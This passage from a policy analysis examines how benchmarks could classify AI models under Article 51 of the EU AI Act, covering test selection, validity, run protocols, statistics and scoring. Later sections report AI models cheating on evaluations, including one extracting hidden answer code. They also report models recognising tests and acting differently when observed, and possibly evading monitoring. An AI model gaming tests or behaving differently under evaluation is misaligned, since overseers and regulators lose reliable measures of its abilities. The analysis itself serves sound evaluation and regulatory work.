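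Hobbhahn and colleagues expected their basket to become outdated and recommend updating it every six months, phasing out saturated tests and adding new ones. Their data date from February 2025, so three updates would have been due by now. By their reasoning, though perhaps not by their rule, the basket as published is no longer appropriate for identifying the most advanced models.

### Construct validity

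Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly, and "reasoning" in a language model poses the same problem. A benchmark's designers choose an ability, turn it into tasks, score the answers and draw a conclusion about the ability. A mistake at any of these steps can make the conclusion invalid.

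*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as a worked example. It judges the benchmark generally valid for school mathematics despite some weaknesses, but is more cautious about treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general. GSM8K's designers said what they wanted to measure, wrote the problems from scratch, had people check them, and gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic slips would not be mistaken for failures of reasoning. However, they did not analyse the errors, and models do markedly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, which suggests that the originals have leaked into training data.

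A set of civil service exam questions in AGIEval, a collection of human exams, is supposed to measure logical reasoning. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated the questions for the abilities needed to answer them and found that most also demand considerable skill in several other areas. A model can therefore fail for lack of knowledge or reading comprehension and appear bad at logic. They also found that the questions in TimeQA, a test of reasoning about time, cover such a narrow and low range of difficulty that a model's progress beyond that range would not show.

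The choice of questions matters even when the subject is right. Bean and colleagues give the example of mathematics exams that ban calculators, where examiners pick numbers easy to work with. A high score on such an exam doesn't predict how well a model will handle large numbers, a known weakness of language models.

Benchmarks that share a label may not be comparable either. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of research by Zhou and colleagues, the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another because the second is much more demanding. A provider that could choose its own reasoning test would have considerable influence over how its model is classified.

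### How common the problems are

Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They narrowed these to 2,189 by keyword and used a small language model to screen out most of those. Then 29 experts selected and reviewed 445 papers that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. Almost every paper they reviewed had a weakness in at least one area.

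About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so in most cases a reader can't tell whether a small lead is real. This may be the most serious finding for Article 51, because classifying a model under it means comparing that model with others.

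Two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers for the review agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, such as SWE-bench Verified.

In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 studies from the previous ten years on the shortcomings of benchmarks. These range from contaminated data and poor documentation to commercial incentives and the gaming of results. Three of these researchers also edited the study by Hobbhahn and colleagues, which cites the review as a reason to choose benchmarks with care. The people who published the basket for the JRC therefore knew these problems well, but the proposal still has no validity criterion. A selection body could add one with little effort by requiring the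 eight-heading checklist from Bean and colleagues for every candidate.

### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

A second group of JRC experts (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rejected average benchmark scores in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*. They point out that benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how often a guess succeeds, so an average over several of them has no clear meaning. They wanted to establish whether a model is general-purpose at all, the question in Article 3(63), but their measure of capability could also be used for Article 51 with a higher threshold.

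Zhou and colleagues developed the method, called ADeLe (annotated demand levels), and published a version of their work in *Nature* in 2026. They wrote 18 scales for what a question can demand of whoever answers it. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning or verbal comprehension, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with a description and examples for each level. A separate number records how hard the answer is to guess.

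Zhou and colleagues illustrate the rating with a logic puzzle. Every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D and every D is an E, and the question is what follows about A and E. The correct answer is nothing, but seeing this requires noticing that each step leaves the relation open. They suggest level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for modelling other people's minds. A well-known psychological test has roughly the reverse profile. Sally puts her marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This might be level 4 for modelling minds, but it requires no quantitative reasoning.

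Evaluators run the model on a large set of rated questions and analyze one scale at a time. For logical reasoning, they group the questions by level and drop any that demand more of another ability than of logic, so that a lack of knowledge, for example, isn't mistaken for poor reasoning. They then plot the share of correct answers at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. On questions like the one about A and E, a model with a logical ability of 4 would have about an even chance of answering correctly, while a model with an ability of 2 would probably fail however much it knew.

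Unlike an average score, the ability score doesn't depend on how many hard questions the test contains. For knowledge of the natural sciences, Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of the selected questions correctly and had an ability score of 4.3. Zhou and colleagues note that if evaluators repeated the hardest questions hundreds of times, the average would fall below 40% but the ability score would stay at 4.3. A regulator could therefore replace questions that are no longer useful without changing the threshold, which isn't possible with the basket approach.

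A language model, GPT-4o, assigned the ratings, so their reliability is open to question. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people. This is good agreement, but five people is a small panel for a measure with legal consequences. A regulator would also have to keep using the same version of the rating model so that the levels didn't shift when its developer changed it.

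The ratings also predict results, which matters because recital 111 calls for strong predictors. Microsoft reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The preprint instead measures the probability that the method ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong, where 0.5 is chance. Averaged over 15 models, this probability was 0.84 on familiar kinds of questions, 0.81 on tasks held back from the predictor's training and 0.75 when whole benchmarks were held back. The last test is the closest to a regulator's situation, and the method still outperformed the two others tested.

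### From an ability profile to generality

Burden and colleagues started from a list of 14 abilities, based on research into human intelligence, and kept the four domains they thought most relevant: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. They accept that other selections are defensible. A model gets an ability score in each domain, and a rule combines the four scores.

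Suppose that the model with a logical ability of 2 scores 2.0 for quantitative and logical reasoning as a whole and 4.2, 4.0 and 3.6 in the other domains. Its ordinary average is 3.45, but its harmonic mean, which penalises low scores, is 3.16. With a threshold of 3.3, the model would pass on the ordinary average and fail on the harmonic mean. It would also pass under a rule that requires three of the four domains to reach 3.3, despite its weakness in logic. The two averages were much closer for the 15 real models in the study. OpenAI's o1, the best of them, scored 5.33 on the ordinary average and 5.19 on the harmonic mean.

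Where the cutoff is set matters far more. The authors don't prescribe one, but they say 4.0 fits regulatory expectations and matches intuitions about which models are truly general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. In their table, however, GPT-4o scores only 3.90. Llama 3.1 405B also falls short with 3.73, although its training compute was nearly four times the Act's threshold for systemic risk. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 passes with 4.13.

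That last result could be a success for the method, because an ability test detects much of what a distilled model has gained from its teacher that a compute count misses. It could also follow from the choice of domains, since none of the four measures knowledge. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, while training in step-by-step reasoning mainly improves logic and related skills. Both explanations are probably partly right. Leaving out knowledge would be hard to justify for Article 51, since expert knowledge of biology or chemistry is part of what makes a leading model both useful and dangerous.

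Burden and colleagues would also tie the levels to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 can solve a level 3 question. This would make the scale easier to explain in court, but directly confirming that a question belongs at level 5 would be impractical because it would mean testing around 100,000 people. Burden and colleagues therefore suggest extrapolating from easier questions. The relevant population is also unclear, because a physics question that almost no one in a general sample can solve may be routine for physicists.

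ADeLe takes all of its questions from 20 existing benchmarks, so wrong answer keys and leaked questions in those benchmarks affect it too. Going by the list in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, more than a third of the questions come from MMLU-Pro. Although the scale has no upper limit, measuring the leading models of 2026 would require adding much harder questions. In early 2025, o1 answered 84% of the current questions correctly, and its average ability of 5.33 is already above the highest level that the scales describe.

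### Both approaches against Annex XIII

Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider when it designates a model under Article 51(1)(b). It is the Act's most detailed description of the capabilities that matter, though it doesn't formally govern the choice of tests under point (a).

| Annex XIII consideration | Six-test basket | ADeLe and the four domains |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks without additional training | Yes, for six kinds of task | Yes, for 63 tasks, with predictions for others |
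| Adaptability to new, distinct tasks | Not directly | Partly, through learning within a single question |
| Autonomy | Partly, through the two agent tests | No; planning is on the list of 14 abilities but not among the four |
| Access to tools | Basic software tools in the agent tests | Left to policymakers |
| Input and output modalities | Text and code only | Tests for each modality in principle, text only so far |

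The basket is better for assessing autonomy and tool use, while ADeLe is better for assessing breadth and adaptability. But the basket's evidence on autonomy depends on SWE-bench Verified, which its publisher has abandoned, and MLE-Bench, which covers only one profession. Neither approach tests whether a model can learn a new skill over days of work or after further training, or whether it can pursue a goal for long periods without help.

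The easiest gap to overlook is that the basket tests only models that produce text. The Commission's guidelines accept that a model that generates images or video can be general-purpose, and Annex XIII refers to thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each modality. But a video generator that cannot produce text would score nothing on the basket, however capable it is. Burden and colleagues propose equivalent tests for each modality, but Microsoft still describes extending ADeLe beyond text as future work. For models that cannot produce text, there is currently no proposed capability test, only the compute threshold and the Commission's power to designate.

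For text models, the two approaches work better together. The basket needs new tests, and ADeLe ratings could show which candidates measure a distinct ability over a wide enough range of difficulty. The AI Office could have candidates rated before anyone runs them, add agent tests that have passed an independent audit, and keep some questions hidden. This would cost more than $1,000 and take more than three days, but the AI Office would pay most of the cost once per update, and each provider would only have to run the updated basket.

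## Running the tests

A provider with an agreed list of benchmarks must still decide how to run them: what instructions to give the model, how long to let it reason, what software to connect it to and what counts as a correct answer. These choices can change a score by 30 percentage points or more, enough to move one of the best models in a comparison to near the bottom.

Hobbhahn and colleagues want the regulator to publish exact instructions, so that all providers who test their own models use the same procedure. On the four question-and-answer tests, the model reasons step by step before it answers, sees no worked examples and runs at a temperature of 1 (temperature controls how random its choice of words is). Testers run MMLU-Pro once and average three runs of each of the other tests. For the agent tests, the model gets a shell for running commands, a Python interpreter and a code-editing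 tool. The regulator could also supply the whole set-up in Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework that already includes most of the proposed tests.

### Prompts, temperature and repeated runs

Testers often put a few worked examples before each question to show the model what kind of answer they want, as the original MMLU-Pro prompts do. However, in *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that worked examples consistently lowered their reasoning model's performance, so they removed the examples from the prompts. The JRC study's rule against examples therefore suits reasoning models but may lower other models' scores.

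Even without examples, the wording of the instructions affects the result. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) studied pipelines in which one language model grades or labels text. The usual error estimates ignored prompt wording and the choice of grading model, and they were 53% to 70% too small in his safety and ideology applications. Adding questions doesn't solve this, because every question uses the same instructions. The figures may not apply to multiple-choice tests, which need no grader, but wording still affects the results of those tests. A regulator that fixes one prompt makes the test repeatable, though the prompt may suit some models better than others. Averaging over several wordings would reduce that risk.

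A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token. At a temperature of 0 it always takes the most probable one, and at 1 it draws at random according to the probabilities. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to 0 to get the same answer every time, because it can change what the test measures. In one of his examples, a model takes a true/false test, and its probability of choosing the right answer is spread evenly between one third and 1 across the questions. At a temperature of 1, its expected score is 67%. At 0, it scores 75% with the same knowledge, because the right answer is the more probable one on three quarters of the questions.

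Guo and colleagues also avoided a temperature of 0 because DeepSeek-R1 repeated itself more at that setting and its scores varied more between versions. They used 0.6, so the JRC study's uniform setting of 1 would test the model under conditions its developers didn't choose.

At any temperature above 0, a second run gives somewhat different answers. Miller distinguishes this noise from the noise due to the choice of questions, which repeated runs can't reduce. In his example with evenly spread difficulty, a second run removes a third of the total variance, and no number of runs can remove more than two thirds. By the same formula, three runs remove 44%, while the 64 runs that Guo and colleagues used for GPQA Diamond would remove about 66%. Three runs are therefore a sensible compromise for small tests, and one is enough for MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions.

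The protocol also has to specify how testers combine the runs. An average estimates how often a single attempt succeeds. A majority vote usually gives a higher score, but it measures what the model can do with many attempts.

### Token limits and the DeepSeek-R1 error

The JRC study's settings for the question-and-answer tests don't include a limit on the length of the response, although this is what went wrong in its own trial. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. If it reaches the limit first, it submits nothing and the question counts as wrong. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek-R1 constantly ran out of tokens. Guo and colleagues allowed it up to 32,768 per response, with very different results:

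| Model | MMLU-Pro, JRC trial | MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek's paper | GPQA Diamond, JRC trial | GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek's paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 77.5% | 78.0% | 56.1% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 75.9% | 55.1% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 84.0% | 7.1% | 71.5% |

The MMLU-Pro score that DeepSeek reported for the model would have been the highest in the trial, but the model came 31st of 33 overall, far below DeepSeek-V3, an older model with the same base. For the other two models, which were tested without a fault, the JRC's MMLU-Pro scores are within half a point of the developers' scores, but its GPQA Diamond scores are 4 and 9 points lower. Differences in prompts, temperature and number of runs could all have contributed to these gaps.

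Comparing the score with random guessing would have caught the error. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so guessing should give about 25%, and a score of 7.1% suggests that most answers are missing. Another reasoning model in the trial, QwQ-32B-Preview, scored 2.7% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%, yet it solved 80.5% of the HumanEval programming exercises. Some scores may also be too high. The results table lists Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at 73.3% on MATH level 5 and GPT-4o at 47.6%. The researchers filled in a few missing values statistically, which might explain the Llama score. They describe the trial as a proof of concept and say that a real implementation would have to be much more rigorous.

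A sound protocol would set a generous token limit, report the share of responses that reach it and require a new run if that share is more than a few percent. Removing the limit would make tests expensive and favour models that reason at great length. A fixed limit can also change the ranking of models, so a regulator would learn more from scores at two or three limits than from scores at only one.

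### Tools and the software around the model

Access to tools can change what a knowledge test measures. Guo and colleagues expect that web access would substantially raise DeepSeek-R1's score on GPQA, and the human experts they compare it with had that access. For agent tasks, the model can't act without a harness, the program that gives it the task, carries out its commands and returns the results. Even a plain harness involves design choices. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that the basic agent supplied with Inspect lacks robust editing tools, which would disadvantage every model on software repairs, though not necessarily equally.

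ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the harness can matter. It is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and the score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two sets of results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores by reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons:

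| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. As a result, Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Both figures far exceed the $1,000 that Hobbhahn and colleagues consider reasonable for one benchmark.

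OpenAI had already tested these two features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described the results in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

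Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web had published the same comparison itself. On the Standard harness alone, Astra leads by 55 points instead of 92. Astra is the stronger model either way, but a regulator that set a cutoff between their scores could make a serious mistake if those scores came from different harnesses.

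Adding tools also changes what the test measures. A third harness let Astra run its own code, and Astra built a custom set of tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that tracked moving patrols. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A classification protocol therefore has to list the tools and give the same ones to the reference model, whose score sets the threshold.

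### The scoring rule and GPT-5.6 Sol

Agent tasks are harder to score than multiple-choice tests, because a model may reach the target by a route the designers meant to forbid. Whether that counts as success can decide the result. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR uses a suite of software tasks and normally counts cheating as failure, defining it as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

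| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos, while the highest would put it far ahead of both. If a regulator used the time horizon to classify models, the way the regulator treated cheating could determine whether Sol was judged to match the most advanced models.

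Each rule has a flaw. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success rewards a different skill, although finding weaknesses in software is also relevant to systemic risk. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful to METR for assessing a strong model, which is why that interval is so wide. The best remedy is to fix the tasks and run them again with instructions that clearly state what is allowed. METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

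The rule would also change some models' scores much more than others', even though it looks neutral. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, measures cheating with a benchmark called CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok.

Time horizons also depend on the human completion times used to measure each task's difficulty. An independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), accounted for people who attempted a task and failed, which raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The absolute number of hours is therefore sensitive to how human times are estimated, but comparisons over time seem more robust.

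More difficult tasks will make scoring harder still. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes longer and more open-ended tasks that METR has since added. In one, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers grade them. The researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such a task measures judgment, which automatic tests mostly miss, but the score depends on who the graders are. A legal protocol would need several graders, written criteria and a check on how often the graders agree.

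### Sampling error

Even a perfectly run test contains only a sample of the questions its designers could have asked. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is:

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The best GPQA Diamond score in the JRC trial was 71.7%, or 142 of 198 questions. The standard error is √(0.717 × 0.283 / 198), which is about 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 65.4% to 78.0%. Across repeated samples of 198 questions, about 95% of intervals calculated this way should contain the model's underlying score.

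The approximation is poor for small tests and for scores near 0% or 100%. A model with a perfect score would get an interval of zero width, as if there were no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that, in simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. It recommends a Bayesian method or the Wilson interval, which allows for the larger uncertainty near the ends of the scale. For 190 correct answers out of 198, or 96%, the simple formula gives 93.2% to 98.7% and the Wilson interval 92.2% to 97.9%. For the proposed 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, 40 successful repairs give a Wilson interval of 67% to 89%, which is too wide to separate most leading models.

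Classification depends on the difference between two models' scores, which a regulator can estimate more precisely with a record of individual answers. Suppose the reference model answers 142 of the 198 questions correctly and a new model answers 129, 6.6 points fewer. If a regulator knows only the two totals, the margin of error on the difference is 9.1 points, so the gap could be due to chance. But the models answered the same questions and probably got many of the same ones wrong. Miller recommends comparing the results question by question, which removes this shared variation. If the correlation between the models' results is 0.5, the margin falls to 6.5 points, and the gap just exceeds it. A regulator can make this comparison only if it has kept the reference model's answer to every question.

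More questions also help, but a comparison can require many of them. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that can calculate how many are needed. By the standard formula, detecting the difference between scores of 70% and 75% four times out of five takes about 1,250 questions for each model if their results are independent. Running the same questions again is no substitute for adding new ones. Three runs of GPQA Diamond produce 594 answers but cover only 198 questions, and a tester who treats the answers as independent will understate the standard error. Translated questions cause the same problem. MGSM consists of 250 mathematics problems in several languages, 2,500 questions in all, and Miller found that its true standard error was nearly twice what the formula for independent questions gave.

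### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated for a model if its questions or answers were in that model's training data. Contamination can distort classification in both directions. A contaminated model looks more capable than it is. If the reference model is contaminated, the threshold is set too high, and an equally capable model with clean training data falls below it.

The provider can search its training data for the test questions. Guo and colleagues deleted any text that shared a sequence of ten words with a test question or reference solution, which removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. They acknowledge that this method misses paraphrases and that benchmarks from before 2024 may still be contaminated. It would also miss translated questions. Outsiders usually can't run such a search because they don't have the data.

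They can instead use questions that are newer than the training data. DeepSeek-R1's base model has a knowledge cutoff of July 2024, and its developers tested it on a later Chinese mathematics competition and on programming problems published from August 2024 onwards. It solved 78.8% of the competition problems and 65.9% of the programming problems, so memorised test items can't account for most of its ability. Hidden test sets serve the same purpose, but sampling error limits what they can show. With 198 public and 198 hidden questions, a drop from 90% on the public set to 85% on the hidden set is within the margin of error, so only a larger gap would be good evidence of contamination.

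A model with tools can also find the answers during the test. With web access, it can search for a published answer key, and poorly configured test software may leave one on the same computer. Testers need to restrict access to such material and read a sample of the logs, since they can't tell from a correct final answer where the model got it.

### Deliberate underperformance

Most companies want high benchmark scores, but the duties of the upper tier give them a reason to want low ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues distinguish between a provider that makes the model itself perform worse and one that tests a capable model badly. They would forbid providers from training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and they expect statistical analysis or whistleblowers to expose violations. They also think concern for reputation would deter cheating, because a low score suggests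 to customers that the model is poor.

That deterrent is weak if a provider can advertise a high score from an elaborate set-up and report a lower one to the Commission from a plain test. Both scores could be accurate, though the difference would at least give the Commission a reason to investigate. Agent tests leave the most room for weak testing, since the proposal sets only the minimum tools, not how the provider combines them.

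A model might also underperform without the provider intending it, if it recognises a test and changes its behaviour. Evidence that models recognise tests accumulated during 2026. METR observed that Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research lab Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could also recognise tests. Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, as reported in *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026).

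A small experiment shows how recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

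This evidence concerns safety tests and cheating. None of it shows a model deliberately failing a capability test, let alone to avoid classification. But it shows that a model can behave differently in a test than in use, so a regulator can't assume that a low score reflects low ability.

Besides using hidden test sets, the authority could rerun the tests itself. If it gets a substantially better result with the methods the provider claimed to use, Hobbhahn and colleagues would give the authority's result precedence. This gives providers a good reason to test properly, but a provider that openly declares a weak method may be reporting exactly what that method produces, in which case rerunning it would not give a better result. The authority should therefore also be able to use a stronger method, provided that it tests the reference model in the same way. The Commission would need access to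 the model, which depends on its powers under Article 92.

Re-running a test doesn't help if the model recognises it each time and lowers its performance. Hidden questions may not help either, because a new question can still look like a test. More realistic tasks would make recognition harder, and testers could compare the model's test results with its work for ordinary users. They could also read its unedited reasoning, as METR did for Sol, though a model might not write down everything that affects its answer. METR warns that future models may learn to evade monitoring, and that a traditional evaluation before release can't rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

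### Best performance or equal conditions

Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that classification only has to establish "relative capability differences", so testers don't need to find the best possible set-up for each model. ARC Prize similarly defends its Standard harness as a minimal interface that allows consistent comparison between providers. OpenAI disagrees and recommends that evaluators retain reasoning and condense long histories, as its own products do, because a score otherwise reflects the harness's limits as well as the model's.

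Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with other models, which favours testing models under equal conditions. Such testing is also cheaper and easier to check. In a search for the best performance, a provider could hardly know in advance when it had done enough, because someone may always find a better prompt or harness. The result would also depend partly on the testers' skill, and a small company might understate its model's ability because it had fewer engineers.

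But the same settings can hold one model back much more than another. A tight token limit disadvantages a model that reasons at length, and worked examples lower DeepSeek-R1's scores but may help older models. If the reference model loses two points under the official conditions and a new model loses thirty, the comparison is unfair even though the procedure was identical. The legal definition also supports stronger testing, because it refers to capabilities, and a model that can solve a task with features its users already have is capable of solving it. The scores "recorded" for the leading models often come from set-ups that their developers chose to get good results, so a plain test of a new model would hold it to an inflated standard.

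Equal conditions are the better starting point, but they should mean equal resources rather than identical software. Both models would get the same tools, information, token limit and scoring rule, while each provider could use its own documented method for managing reasoning and long histories. The regulator would also run a plain harness for comparison, much as ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. If only one of the two results reaches the threshold, the higher one should normally prevail, unless it came from cheating or contamination. A high score obtained fairly shows that the model has the ability, and the lower score may only reflect a weak test.

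This would take more resources than the JRC study's protocol, but the provider could limit the second run to models whose first score is close to the threshold. A model far above the threshold needs no further elicitation to be classified. If the score is low, the provider would first have to rule out the kind of failure that affected DeepSeek-R1 by checking for missing answers and comparing the result with other published scores. The Code of Practice has a separate elicitation rule for models already in the upper tier, where the purpose is to find dangerous abilities rather than just rank models fairly.

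## Turning scores into a classification

Running a set of benchmarks gives each model several percentage scores, but Article 51 requires a yes-or-no classification. Hobbhahn and colleagues combine the percentages into one score and compare it with the score of a reference model, which serves as the threshold for high-impact capabilities. Statistical methods can produce the combined score, but the choice of reference model depends on legal, policy and risk considerations, so they leave it to the authority that enforces the Act.

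### Principal component analysis

The method starts from the trial's table, which has a row for each of 33 models and a column for each of the four question-and-answer tests. A gain of ten points may be large on one test and ordinary on another, so the method first standardises each column by subtracting the column's mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. On GPQA Diamond, the mean is about 39% and the standard deviation about 15 points, so GPT-4o's score of 43.9% becomes 0.3 standard deviations above the mean.

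Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across the models. With only two tests, each model could be plotted as a point on a graph. Models that do well on one test mostly do well on the other, so the points form a long, thin cloud running from weak to strong. The first principal component is the line along the length of that cloud, and a model's position on the line is its score. Four tests need four dimensions, but the calculation is the same. A second component, at right angles to the first, captures the largest remaining difference, for example between models that program well but know little science and models with the opposite strengths.

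Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret the first component as general capability, following a 2024 paper by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto. The four standardised tests contribute almost equally, from 23% for HumanEval to 26% for MMLU-Pro. If P, G, M and H stand for the raw scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, MATH level 5 and HumanEval, written as fractions, the formula is:

Score = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

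GPQA Diamond has the largest multiplier because its scores are closest together. A combined score of 0 is the average of the 33 models, and full marks on every test would give 4.90.

One of the legal questions the Act leaves open is whether to compare models as a whole or skill by skill, and using a single score means comparing them as a whole. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest in the trial, at 3.107. OpenAI's o1-preview did better on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, but o3-mini's 22-point lead in mathematics outweighed that.

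PCA also gives the least weight to the test that agrees least with the others, which works against the aim of a diverse basket. A test of a separate, dangerous skill could have little influence because it measures something the other tests miss. However, the proposal allows the authority to set the weights itself, based on expert opinion about which tests matter.

### GPT-4o and its neighbours

The trial uses GPT-4o as the reference model, a choice that Hobbhahn and colleagues call arbitrary. Its score is:

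2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 ≈ 0.98

The published figure is 0.993, and the small difference comes from rounding in the formula. Eight models score higher, so nine of the 33 would have high-impact capabilities. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral AI, is the highest-scoring model below the threshold, at 0.942.

The gap between the two is 0.051. One GPQA Diamond question is worth 3.27/198, or about 0.0165, so Mistral Large would need four more correct answers to move ahead. But the standard error on its GPQA Diamond score is about 3.5 percentage points, or seven questions. Averaging three runs would reduce this to perhaps five questions, which is still more than four.

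HumanEval is also a small test, and the two tests together give the combined score a standard error of about 0.13. If two models' results correlate at 0.5, the 95% margin on the difference between their scores is about 0.25. Qwen2.5-72B (1.108) and GPT-4o mini (0.798) also fall within that margin, so the trial can't reliably place three of the 32 other models on either side of the line.

These models are a small share of the table, but a provider and the Commission would be most likely to disagree about them. A score within the margin should lead to more testing with new questions, and shouldn't by itself settle the classification either way.

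### Faults in the table

Hobbhahn and colleagues name only one fault in the table, DeepSeek-R1's failed run, but they say there are many and that they may not have found them all. Several other entries look wrong. Llama 3 8B scores 47.7% on MATH level 5, while the much larger Llama 3 70B scores 25.5%. Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model from 2023, scores six points higher than GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. Llama 3.1 8B gets 10.6% on the same test, far less than guessing should give.

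Llama 2 13B scores exactly zero on three tests and 39.3% on GPQA Diamond. Llama 2 7B has the same GPQA Diamond score, which is also the average of the column. Both 39.3% scores are probably estimates filled in for missing values.

Such errors also affect other models' scores, because the formula uses the mean and standard deviation of every column. On HumanEval, the standard deviation is about 23 points, but it falls to about 10 without the four models that score below 25%, which include DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 2 13B. The formula divides by the standard deviation, so if nothing else changed, removing those four would make each HumanEval point count for more than twice as much. A few failed runs by weak or badly tested models can therefore change how the formula ranks the strong ones.

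A regulator would need to check every row of the table before fitting the formula, then publish the table and the weights. It would also need a new formula for the full basket, because the trial left out the two agent tests.

### What the robustness checks measure

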